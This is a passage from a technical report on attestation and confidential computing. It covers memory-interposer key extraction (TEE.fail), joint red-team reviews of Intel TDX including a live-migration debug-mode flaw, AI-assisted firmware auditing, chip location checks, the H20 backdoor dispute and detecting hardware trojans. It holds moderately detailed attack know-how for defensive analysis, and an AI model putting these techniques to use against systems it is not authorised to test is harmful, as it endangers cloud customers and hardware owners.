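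The manufacturers' assumption fits a guarded data centre best. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, so an outsider is unlikely to reach the memory. An employee might, although it would be difficult to fit an interposer to a live server without anyone noticing. For a company running models in its own building or with a large cloud provider, TEE.fail probably matters less than flaws attackers can exploit over a network.

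A customer who rents a server from an unfamiliar host cannot see who has access to it. The Ritual employee points out that he could run Google's start-up firmware in his basement, and the Intel report would look as if it came from Google's cloud. Some blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid report join. He found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other admission controls or added them.

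For a robot, the risk of a physical attack on memory depends on who is checking the attestation report. An owner who wants to know whether a repair shop altered the firmware has no reason to attack the robot's memory. But a manufacturer may use attestation to protect its model from the owner, or to confirm that the owner has not removed a speed limit. The owner is then the potential attacker, and can keep the robot on a workbench for months. Chuang and colleagues attacked servers with removable memory modules, so their result does not show how hard a robot's computer would be to attack. Many robots lack confidential computing protection altogether. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that the Jetson Orin, the type of module used in research versions of the G1, does not have the hardware for NVIDIA's confidential computing.

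### Repairs available in 2026

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a network that puts NVIDIA's GPU report inside Intel's report on the virtual machine, in a field that Intel's signature covers, so an outsider can no longer swap one GPU report for another. Intel also offers a service that checks both reports in one procedure for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 (Intel, 2026). Neither method stops an attacker with a stolen Intel key, who can put a borrowed GPU report into a forged Intel one.

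A server can link an attestation report to the user's connection by including a fingerprint of its web certificate in the report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* proposes two ways to link the report to the connection without changing the web service.

Most methods for proving where a machine is actually prove who is responsible for it. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an organisation issues a certificate for the unique number of each processor it owns. The verifier checks the ordinary attestation report, then looks for the processor's number in the organisation's certificate. A key extracted from the attacker's own server fails this check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a processor that the organisation has not certified. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. The prototype covers Intel, AMD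 and Arm, but Sakurai could test the Arm version only on emulated hardware.

Intel has its own version, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The Ritual employee wrote earlier in 2026 that Intel had not yet released the tools for it, but according to Sakurai, Intel was shipping them with its attestation software by September. The tools work only with Intel's TEEs. AMD lets cloud providers sign reports with a key that identifies the provider, but this option does not seem to be open to other organisations.

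Azure already vouches that a virtual machine is running in its cloud. It is less clear whether Google does the same. Rezabek (2026), a Ritual employee, notes that Google signs certificates for its virtual machines' software TPMs, but found no Google signature tied to the Intel or AMD report.

Customers who don't want to rely on the host alone have fewer options. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a register of processors that its members have traced to a particular site, at first by checking in person. The alliance plans to adopt the method in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which links a virtual machine's attestation report to the server's TPM. This takes around half a second when the TPM is a physical chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses timing differences to identify a rented GPU and its place in the network, without special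 hardware.

A certificate of ownership is only as reliable as the owner's security. If the owner sells the server without revoking the certificate, it goes out of date. Someone could also extract a server's key while the server is in the supply chain and use it after the buyer has certified the machine. Sakurai leaves this threat to the buyer, who can reset an Intel server's attestation identity on arrival.

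**New memory encryption.** The lasting repair would be to add something that changes with every write:

C = E<sub>K</sub>(address, counter, data)

Repeated data looks different each time if the encryption includes a changing value. Intel used this kind of encryption in its older TEE for personal computers, which protected up to 512 megabytes of memory. It dropped the changing value so that servers could protect about a terabyte at full speed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors through an update. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix.

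AMD has made smaller repairs. Its processors now check at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and the attestation report shows that the check took place. The check stops an earlier attack, BadRAM, but not Battering RAM, which creates the duplicate addresses after the check has finished. AMD's Zen 5 processors also hide ciphertext from the host's software, but not from someone reading it from the memory module.

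### Which conclusions a valid report supports

The table assumes that the verifier has checked the signature, certificates, nonce and reference values, and that the cryptography itself is sound.

| Claim | Status | Assumption or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a key that the manufacturer certified signed this report | Proved | |
| Nobody has altered the report since | Proved | |
| The signer produced it after receiving the nonce | Proved | |
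| The device measured this approved firmware at start-up | Proved under an assumption | The key has not leaked, and the root of trust works |
| The firmware is as recent as the report states | Proved under an assumption | The secret behind the version-specific keys has not leaked |
| The GPU is attached to the customer's virtual machine | Proved under an assumption | The report on the virtual machine is genuine, and its software checked the link |
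| The user's connection ends inside that virtual machine | Proved under an assumption | The report covers the connection's certificate or keys |
| A named organisation is responsible for the machine | Proved under an assumption | The organisation has certified the processor and keeps its list up to date |
| The program has followed only permitted paths since it started | Not addressed by ordinary reports | WarpGuard offers partial evidence if the operating system and drivers are honest |
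| The model's weights in memory are unchanged | Not addressed | Start-up measurements do not follow later changes to data |
| The firmware has no flaws or back doors | Not addressed | A hash identifies code without judging it |
| Components that sent no measurements are sound | Not addressed | Examples are the Mali microcontroller and unmeasured ACPI tables |
| Nobody has tampered with the hardware | Not addressed | The customer has to trust whoever has had physical access |

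## What joint red-teaming finds and cannot rule out

An attestation report can show which firmware a machine started with, but not whether that firmware has flaws. In joint red-teaming, a product's maker works with a customer or an outside team to search for exploitable flaws. The best-documented examples are three reviews of Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the trusted execution environment on the company's server processors. Google's engineers did two with Intel, and Microsoft's did the other. The three teams confirmed 21 vulnerabilities. The most serious one in the latest review was in a feature that an earlier team had already examined closely.

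### What the two sides agree on

The maker and the outside team first need a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what they can already do. For TDX, the attacker controls the whole host, including its start-up firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines). A finding counts as a vulnerability only if it lets this attacker do something TDX is supposed to prevent. Shutting down a customer's virtual machine does not count, because whoever runs a server can always do that.

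The two sides also agree on which parts the team will examine and what Intel will hand over. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Intel gave the first Google team design documents and the source code of the TDX module, the program that stands between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machines. Intel's engineers answered questions through a shared issue tracker and regular meetings. But TDX was so complex that the team examined only the parts it considered most important.

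Joint reviews also raise the question of when to publish. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* that Intel supplied corrected versions between September and December 2025 but set February 2026 as the publication date for the second Google review. Cloud companies needed months to test the update, because a fault in such privileged software can disrupt their whole service, and their customers needed time to adjust their attestation policies. Google agreed to wait. During those months, however, an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it against customers who have not heard of it.

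### Three reviews of Intel TDX

| | Google and Intel, TDX 1.0 | Microsoft and Intel, TDX 1.5 | Google and Intel, TDX 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Nine months in 2022 | Four months in 2023 | Five months in 2025 |
| Published | April 2023 | August 2024 | February 2026 |
| Code | Before release | Before release | Public release |
| Way of running the code | None | Emulator | Real server |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 10 | 6 | 5 |
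| Lesser findings | 5 changes to strengthen the design | 15 recommendations | 35 bugs, weaknesses and suggestions |
| Highest severity score, out of 10 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Version 1.5 added almost 35,000 lines of code to the TDX module, and the teams had different tools, scopes and amounts of time, so the drop in vulnerabilities found does not show that TDX became twice as safe.

Joint reviews are good at finding logic errors, which the other checks miss. Only two of the ten vulnerabilities in version 1.0 involved careless memory handling, and most of the rest came from the complexity of Intel's processors. The worst was a mistake in how the processor left a highly privileged mode, which could have let untrusted code run in that mode. A bill of materials would not have revealed this mistake, and a measurement would have matched the approved code.

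The Microsoft team found a way to forge attestation. A small helper virtual machine handles the encryption keys when a confidential virtual machine moves between servers. Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) describe in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* how a malicious helper could give the keys to the host, which could then rewrite the moving machine's measurements to match those of a customer's machine. In *Compromising confidential compute and then fixing it*, a talk about the review, Hania and Netzer said that most of the flaws came from gaps between the two companies' threat models. This is a good argument for joint reviews, because a maker working alone may never notice that its customers' assumptions differ from its own.

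None of the three teams reviewed the source code of MCHECK, the Intel firmware that checks a server's configuration before TDX starts. Intel delivers MCHECK encrypted. The rest of TDX depends on it, and Aktas and colleagues acknowledged that some of their conclusions were "based on trust". All three reviews also excluded SGX, the older Intel system whose programs sign TDX attestation reports. TEE.fail later extracted those programs' signing keys from SGX.

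### The flaw in moving a running machine

Cloud companies move running virtual machines between servers so they can repair or update a server without interrupting customers. TDX 1.5 extended this to confidential virtual machines. The TDX module on the first server encrypts the virtual machine's memory and settings, and the untrusted host carries the encrypted data to the second server. The TDX module there decrypts the data and rebuilds the virtual machine.

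One of the settings turns on debug mode, which lets the host read and change everything in the virtual machine. The module rejected any setting that turned on debug mode during an import, but Swidowski and colleagues found that it checked each setting only as it arrived and never checked the finished result. An import could pause to let the host do other work. During the pause, nothing marked the machine as half imported, so the host could still call the ordinary function for creating a new machine, which permits debug mode. If that function failed, it did not undo the settings it had already changed, and the import could then resume with debug mode on.

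The host could now read the key that protected the rest of the migration and use it to read the virtual machine's entire memory. Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated this on a real server. The flaw, CVE-2025-30513, also defeated the usual use of attestation. A host can start a migration at any time, so it could wait until the virtual machine had passed attestation and received its secrets, as Google explained in a post quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise*.

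Intel fixed the flaw by adding a marker that shows an import has begun, which blocks the ordinary creation function. Machines whose owners had not allowed migration were never at risk, and the attestation report shows whether migration is allowed. Google had never turned on live migration for its customers.

### Why an earlier review of version 1.5 did not find it

The Microsoft team concentrated on three features, including live migration. It found missing checks in the import function, including one on whether the arriving machine was allowed to migrate, and Intel added them. When Google's team examined the module two years later, the module was checking the relevant settings during import, but the new flaw allowed them to be changed after the check.

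Neither team explains why the flaw went unnoticed. One likely reason is that Hania and colleagues mostly studied what a host could do by altering the migrated data, whereas the 2025 flaw depends on the order in which the host calls the module's functions and requires no change to the data. The teams' tools may also have mattered. Microsoft built an emulator, while Google had a real server and wrote software that could call the module's functions one by one and put virtual machines into unusual states. But the emulator was also meant for this kind of experiment, and with either tool someone has to think of trying the right sequence of calls.

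The flaw may also have been absent in 2023. Microsoft examined version 1.5 before its release, and Swidowski and colleagues say only that the flaws they found were in the mid-2025 production release.

*Intel and Microsoft joint security review of Intel TDX 1.5* (Bryant, 2024) reports that Yair Netzer, one of the managers of the Microsoft review, said afterwards that he was "very confident" in TDX. That was probably a fair judgement about the attacks his team had tried. Google's first team reached a similarly limited conclusion when it examined debug mode in version 1.0 and found no way for a host to turn it on in a machine that had started without it. This may well have been right for version 1.0, which could not migrate machines, but it stopped being true once version 1.5 added migration as another way to build a machine.

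### Reviewing firmware without the maker's help

NVIDIA's study of AMI's BMC firmware became a joint effort only after NVIDIA had found the flaws. According to *Breaking BMC* (2023), the notice for an August talk at the DEF CON hackers' conference, NVIDIA's researchers found bugs in AMI's code while analysing one of NVIDIA's own products. They had no agreed scope. They reported 18 vulnerabilities to AMI, which coordinated the fixes with its other customers. NVIDIA published its own CVE numbers without waiting for AMI's so that its customers could act sooner.

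The nine working exploits helped show which flaws mattered. NVIDIA could also use them to test whether its products were vulnerable and whether AMI's patches worked.

A team without source code, such as NVIDIA's, can prove that a flaw exists, but it has more trouble showing that part of the firmware is sound, because it may not have understood or even reached all the code. Sometimes it cannot get started because ordinary tools do not fully unpack the firmware. Security researcher HD Moore collected 374 firmware files from 40 makers for a study of server management devices. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports that 168 of the files unpacked into a complete file system with ordinary tools, and that none of the files from seven of the makers did.

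Outsiders can examine even less when the component is a cloud service, because they have no file to take apart and testing someone else's server without permission may be illegal. A maker that stops answering researchers, as Unitree did in 2025, loses the chance to have them test its fix before release. A very large customer can demand source code as a condition of purchase, but most buyers can't.

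A flaw may remain in devices after it is found. NVIDIA's team confirmed a weakness, dating from 2013, that lets a stranger obtain a scrambled copy of a BMC password and try to guess the password on their own computer. In 2026 Moore found 24,129 devices on the public internet that still had it. The standard for the management protocol requires this behaviour, so a maker cannot fix it and still comply.

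### What AI models added

The second Google team used the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro AI model to examine TDX code. It worked best on flaws that follow a recognisable pattern. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will go and starts on the next instructions early. It discards the results if the prediction is wrong, but this work can leave traces that reveal secret data. The team used Gemini to search 97 functions for code where this could happen, which took about five hours and produced about 200 reports.

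People then spent about three days sorting them. Nearly half were duplicates, and some concerned memory that the attacker could already read. Of the 16 that remained, Intel had already fixed nine, two could not work on current processors, and five were new. Intel gave the five new ones three CVE numbers in total, so Gemini contributed to three of the review's five vulnerabilities. Each of those three scored only 4.1 out of 10.

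Gemini was less reliable on memory and logic errors. Its reports looked convincing and took a long time to verify, and it sometimes overlooked a safety check on the line just before the supposed error. It also tended to stick to its first answer, so the team had a fresh session review each report. Swidowski and colleagues do not credit Gemini with finding the migration flaw, although a Google engineer's comment in Intel's announcement of the review, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), could give the impression that it did.

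Moore's study gives a better idea of what AI models could do by the summer of 2026. He used them to examine 282 firmware versions for BMCs and other management devices. The models unpacked and analysed the code, recorded possible flaws and then tried to disprove them. They processed about 38 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a month. The work produced 620 leads and 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Moore drafted 35 advisories for eight makers.

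Most of the findings require a valid login, but some serious ones let an attacker in without a password. Moore measured about 125,000 management devices on the public internet. Flaws that were already public exposed 2.0% of them to this kind of attack. With the new flaws, the share was 22.9%. Researchers had been studying these devices for more than a decade, so this is strong evidence that earlier reviews missed a lot.

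The models also produced convincing mistakes. Moore lists five suspected flaws that turned out to be harmless. Three had reached a draft advisory, and he had sent two to a manufacturer, with caveats. A manufacturer that receives hundreds of such reports needs people who can tell which ones are real. Telling them apart was also the slowest part of Google's review.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

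If two teams examine the same product separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose the product has N flaws. The first team finds n<sub>1</sub>, the second finds n<sub>2</sub>, and m are on both lists. If the second team is equally likely to find any flaw, whether or not the first team found it, then its share of the first team's flaws should be about the same as its share of all flaws:

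m / n<sub>1</sub> = n<sub>2</sub> / N, and therefore N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m

In a hypothetical example, one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 6 found by both. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50 flaws. The teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 distinct flaws, so about 21 remain to be found.

This also shows why a clean result is weak evidence. The second team was competent, but by this estimate it found only 15 of the 50 flaws, or 30%. Suppose the same team later reviews another product with three flaws and has a 30% chance of finding each. It would miss all three, and give the product a clean report, about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

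The estimate is often too low because teams tend to use similar tools and look in similar places, so they find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If the two hypothetical teams had found 10 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimate would fall to 30. They would have found 25 flaws between them and would expect only five more, even if the product had 50.

In his study, for example, Moore gave eight AI models the same BMC firmware and tracked 12 weaknesses in it.

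| Models that found the weakness | Number of weaknesses |
|---|---|
| All eight | 6 |
| Seven | 2 |
| Five | 1 |
| Three | 1 |
| One | 2 |

Each model found nine of the 12 on average, and a typical pair would have had about eight in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 9 × 9 / 8, or about 10. The pair would also have found about 10 between them, so almost nothing would have seemed left to find. But there were at least two more, and possibly others that all eight models missed. Using several models helps, but they don't count as several independent teams.

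The formula can't be applied directly to the TDX reviews. Intel fixed each team's findings before the next team started, so the later team could not find them again. The overlap would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The code had also changed between reviews. To get a usable estimate, Intel would have to give two teams the same version and scope, and stop them from comparing notes until both had finished. The second team would spend much of its time on flaws that the first had already found.

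A buyer can learn more from a record of failed attacks than from the number of flaws found. For example, Swidowski and colleagues considered whether a host could export the same piece of memory twice and compare the encrypted copies, much as TEE.fail compares repeated values. TDX prevents this by including a counter that changes with every export. The counter has 2<sup>64</sup> values, and Swidowski and colleagues estimated that a host would need about 2,285 years to go through them all before one repeated. This rules out only one attack on one version of TDX, but readers can check the reasoning.

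### The S.A.F.E. programme

Few customers can get the access that Intel gave Google and Microsoft. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware, has a programme to let more customers benefit from a review. Its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., sets out how a device maker can have an approved outside firm review its firmware once, in a form that many customers will accept. The maker then has to show its source code to one reviewer instead of every large buyer.

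The maker chooses the reviewer and negotiates the scope with it. There are three levels:

- Scope 1 covers the source code and design, including secure boot, passwords left in the code, and outdated libraries.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of the device, such as a TEE and the main system.
- Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks.

The maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes. The reviewer's short, signed report must then appear in a public archive before the product can claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. The report summarises the scope, identifies the exact firmware by its hash, and lists vulnerabilities, each with a severity score and a brief description. An operator can use the hash to check whether a firmware file is the one the reviewer examined.

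The full report normally stays confidential. *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), a brochure from the reviewing firm IOActive, shows that this was still normal in March 2026. The reviewer uses the full report to describe its methods and any areas it could not test properly, so a buyer who sees only the short version may not know how thorough the review was.

A short report with no vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), written by employees of the reviewing firm NCC Group, indicates that a report lists no issues once the maker has fixed them all. An empty list could therefore mean that the reviewer found nothing, or that it found 30 flaws and the maker fixed them. If a flaw takes a long time to repair, the maker may also keep it out of the report, typically for up to 90 days.

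Kondziela and colleagues stress that a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result and shows only that a reviewer followed a common method. Microsoft has described the result more generously, as a signed statement about the component's quality. A buyer is safer relying on the narrower description.

Kondziela and colleagues also mention two problems they found in practice. In one device, unclear boundaries between the main system and a new TEE left a way for one to exploit the other. In another, they showed that electrical or similar interference could plausibly defeat secure boot. They do not name either device, so readers cannot tell whether they own one.

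Some makers publish more. Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, in August and September 2023, and the full report is public (NCC Group, 2023). Publishing it was easier than for most products because Caliptra's design was already meant to be open.

### When the maker pays or sets the scope

A reviewer that hopes for more work from a maker has a reason to be lenient. S.A.F.E. provides some protection against this. A reviewer must not be controlled by the company it reviews or affiliated with a firm that sells exploits, and a committee can suspend reviewers that do poor work. A reviewer can also refuse to issue a short report if the maker has not provided enough information.

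A maker can still keep an embarrassing result to itself, because the reviewer publishes only if the maker asks. The public reports are therefore likely to look better than the reviews as a whole. NCC Group also helped define the programme's testing methods, which it was later paid to apply. That is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, but customers should know about it. According to Open Compute Project's *About OCP SAFE*, the programme's leads come from Google and Microsoft, which buy huge amounts of hardware and so have a strong interest in finding its flaws.

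The same two companies have mixed interests in TDX because they sell cloud services that use it, as CRN's *Intel* points out. An undiscovered flaw could hurt their customers, but a loss of confidence in TDX could hurt their sales. The best reason to trust their reviews is that others can check the findings, since the companies published technical details and Intel published the source code. Google's second report is also quite critical. It warns that each new feature gives attackers more code to target, even on servers that do not use the feature, and recommends switches for turning features off, with settings that customers could verify through attestation.

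Intel still decides which findings officially count as vulnerabilities. After academics found a way to infer how many instructions a confidential virtual machine had executed, Intel ruled in October 2024 that its protections were not meant to cover this technique and gave it neither a CVE number nor a severity score (Intel, 2024). A customer who tracks TDX flaws by CVE number would miss it.

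## Checking hardware when its maker is not trusted

Joint reviews require the maker's cooperation, and attestation can be trusted only if the maker is honest. One company usually controls a chip's design, identity key, firmware signatures and reference values, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs. That company could add a secret command to the firmware, sign the altered version and publish the new hash as the reference value. The verifier would then accept the chip's report.

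If the firmware's source code is public and compiling it always produces the same file, anyone can calculate the reference value without asking the maker. But the maker's chip still takes the measurement. The maker could design the chip to report the hash of the public firmware while running something else, or hide a secret command in circuits that no measurement covers.

### China's charge against the H20

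The H20 is a GPU that NVIDIA designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, says that Chinese customers had bought hundreds of thousands of H20s before the US government blocked sales in April 2025. The government reversed that decision in July.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. The regulator was concerned that the chip could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation and supporting material, according to Fortune (2025). It gave two grounds in a statement quoted by TRT World (2025): that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

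Neither ground is evidence about the H20 itself. The statement did not identify any circuit, firmware version or test result, and no teardown supporting the charge appears to have become public since.

NVIDIA replied in a blog post by David Reber, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips contained any of these. Most of the post argues that such features would be a bad idea because hackers could use them too. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a good reason for a company not to build a kill switch, but the post contains nothing an outsider could test, so the only evidence it gives that the H20 has none is NVIDIA's word.

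Even an H20 with nothing hidden in it when sold might not stay that way. Petrie and Aarne suggest that new firmware could make existing AI chips stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorised them. They propose this openly, as a way to enforce agreements, and the proposal does not show that NVIDIA has built such a feature. But a chip that accepts any firmware its maker signs could presumably acquire one after the sale. A buyer can refuse updates, but would then miss security fixes.

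The dispute was never settled in public, and it soon lost most of its commercial importance. In August 2025 Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). NVIDIA later stopped making the H20. Brookings says the company never sold any after the US reversal, but according to TrendForce, NVIDIA's finance chief reported H20 sales of about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

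The US allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China in December 2025, but Chinese companies had not bought any by mid-May 2026. In August NVIDIA was still assuming no revenue from data centre chips in China. Brookings attributes the lack of purchases mainly to China's wish to develop its own chips and its fear that the US will cut off supplies again, so the refusal to buy is weak evidence that Chinese officials believe the chips contain a back door. According to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, so at least one security-sensitive buyer evidently thought the risk acceptable.

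### Chip location checks

The American proposals that the regulator mentioned are meant to catch smugglers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the US think tank CSIS, explains that the bill would require advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, which might include regular location checks. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the bill appears to have added to the Chinese suspicions.

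GPS often doesn't work inside data centres, so the leading proposal uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of "landmark" servers around the world that would send signals to chips and time the replies. If a reply arrives after time t, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

distance ≤ v × t / 2

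where v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore landmark in less than about 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't speed it up. A slow reply is therefore ambiguous, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

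The landmark also has to identify the chip that replied. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* relies on a private key in the chip's root of trust to sign each reply. The document calls such keys "unextractable", and GeoComply sells location checks. The TEE.fail attack stole keys from Intel servers, which is a reason for caution. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could use it to reply from a computer in Singapore.

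This method does not need a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of the same name, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch, so a maker could still add one.

A location check helps the US government verify where a buyer keeps its chips. It doesn't help a buyer who distrusts the maker, because the buyer still has to trust that the code responding to the landmark server does nothing else. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen for CSET, a Georgetown University research group, recommends that a third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. But the US export control agency would certify that third party, so a Chinese buyer probably wouldn't regard it as neutral.

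They conclude that location checks are affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads. Inspectors would still have to visit. Visits have limits too. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that NVIDIA had stopped supplying Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, after inspectors got the impression that the firm did not want them to look at some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang also said he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips.

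The bill is one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence bill in November 2026. The US chip industry's association had called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, NVIDIA's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing.

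NVIDIA already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would require it for "neocloud" providers (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US. Reber's 2025 post had defended optional software under the user's control, in contrast to built-in controls, but for these customers the software is no longer optional. This makes the regulator's remark about mature location technology look less far-fetched, but it isn't evidence that the H20 has a secret feature.

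Governments can also track a shipment without using the chip itself. Gizmodo's *U.S. Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips* relays a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments. NVIDIA denied installing any, and resellers in China removed many of them, according to Wccftech's *The U.S. Is Reportedly Adding Location Tracking Mechanisms to AI Server Shipments* (2025). A buyer can find a tracker like this by opening the equipment with a screwdriver, which is much easier than finding a change inside the chip.

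### Looking for a hardware trojan

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. It usually has a trigger, which activates under some rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage, for example by leaking a key or stopping the chip.

A reviewer with a chip's design files can read the code that describes its circuits and use software to check that each later stage of the design still does the same thing. This may expose a trojan that someone inserted between stages. The reviewer needs files that chip makers guard closely, however, and the check does not show what the factory built.

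**Imaging opened chips.** A laboratory can strip a chip down, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout sent to the factory. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) measured how well this works on four real chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. One team secretly made small changes to the chips' design files, so that the genuine chips no longer matched them, and the other team looked for the differences.

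The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four chips, and AI chips have far finer features than that. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells (small standard blocks of circuitry), which is few enough to check by hand. At the same rate of roughly one in 3,000, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms.

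Some changes to a chip barely show in images of it. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* how to weaken a random number generator by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon in some transistors. The wiring stayed the same, and the generator still passed its built-in self-test.

Imaging is most useful to an honest designer who distrusts a factory. China was in a much worse position with the H20, because it could open as many chips as it liked but presumably had no layout to compare them with. Even a layout would not have revealed a trojan that NVIDIA had put into its own design, because the chip would have matched it. Investigators would then have had to work out what billions of transistors were for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned layout against the code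 that describes the circuits as a problem that still needs research.

**Electrical tests.** A tester can feed data into a finished chip and check the output, or measure its power use and timing and compare them with those of a chip known to be good. This leaves the chip intact, so a buyer can test every unit. But the input that triggers a trojan can be practically impossible to hit by chance. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A dormant trojan may also use so little power that ordinary differences between chips hide it. If every unit has the trojan, the buyer has no good chip to compare with.

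**Traffic monitoring.** A buyer can record everything a machine sends and look for unexplained data or destinations. This needs no help from the maker and works on the whole machine. It can miss a trojan that is still dormant, or one that hides data in encrypted traffic or in the timing of normal messages. Even ordinary traffic can be hard to explain, as the ten-minute recording of Unitree's G1 showed. Blocking traffic may be more useful than monitoring it. A GPU with no route to the internet can't receive a shutdown command from outside, although a date or a pattern in the data it processes could still trigger a shutdown.

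### How many chips to open

Imaging destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the units are altered, and an inspection recognises an altered unit with probability d. One randomly chosen unit then exposes the tampering with probability fd and fails to do so with probability 1 − fd. If each inspection is independent of the others, all n of them fail with probability (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of catching at least one altered unit is therefore

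P = 1 − (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>

To reach 95%, the buyer needs the smallest whole number n for which (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup> is no more than 0.05.

| Share of units altered (f) | Inspections if d = 1 | Inspections if d = 0.5 | Inspections if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

If 1% of units are altered and the inspection is perfect, the buyer has to destroy 299 chips. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, that is about $3 million before laboratory fees.

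A clean sample of 299 units is reasonable evidence that fewer than 1% are altered, but a shipment of 10,000 could still contain dozens of altered units. An attacker who wants to spy on one customer may need only five, and 299 perfect inspections would have about a 14% chance of finding any of them. The buyer also has to pick the sample, because a supplier who chooses which chips go to the laboratory can send good ones.

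The formula also assumes that the inspections are independent. A value of 0.5 for d might mean that each inspection of an altered chip has a separate 50% chance of finding the trojan, in which case more inspections help. It might instead mean that the laboratory always recognises half of all kinds of trojan and never recognises the other half. In that case, if the altered chips all contain the same kind, the chance of success can't rise above 50%, however many chips the buyer opens.

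If a trojan is in the maker's own design, every unit has it, so f = 1 and any chip the buyer opens will contain it. If inspectors can recognise it half the time (d = 0.5), and each attempt is independent, opening five chips gives a 97% chance of finding it. If they cannot recognise it at all, d = 0 and the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − 0)<sup>n</sup> = 0, however many chips they open.

### Hardware that rivals could both accept

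Some researchers have tried to design systems that would work between parties that distrust each other, such as, most often, rival states that have agreed on how to train or use large AI models. Each side wants to check the other without handing over its own models and data. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and studied checks on operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip to monitor the chip's work, and enclosing both to protect them from tampering.

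| Measure | What it would add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
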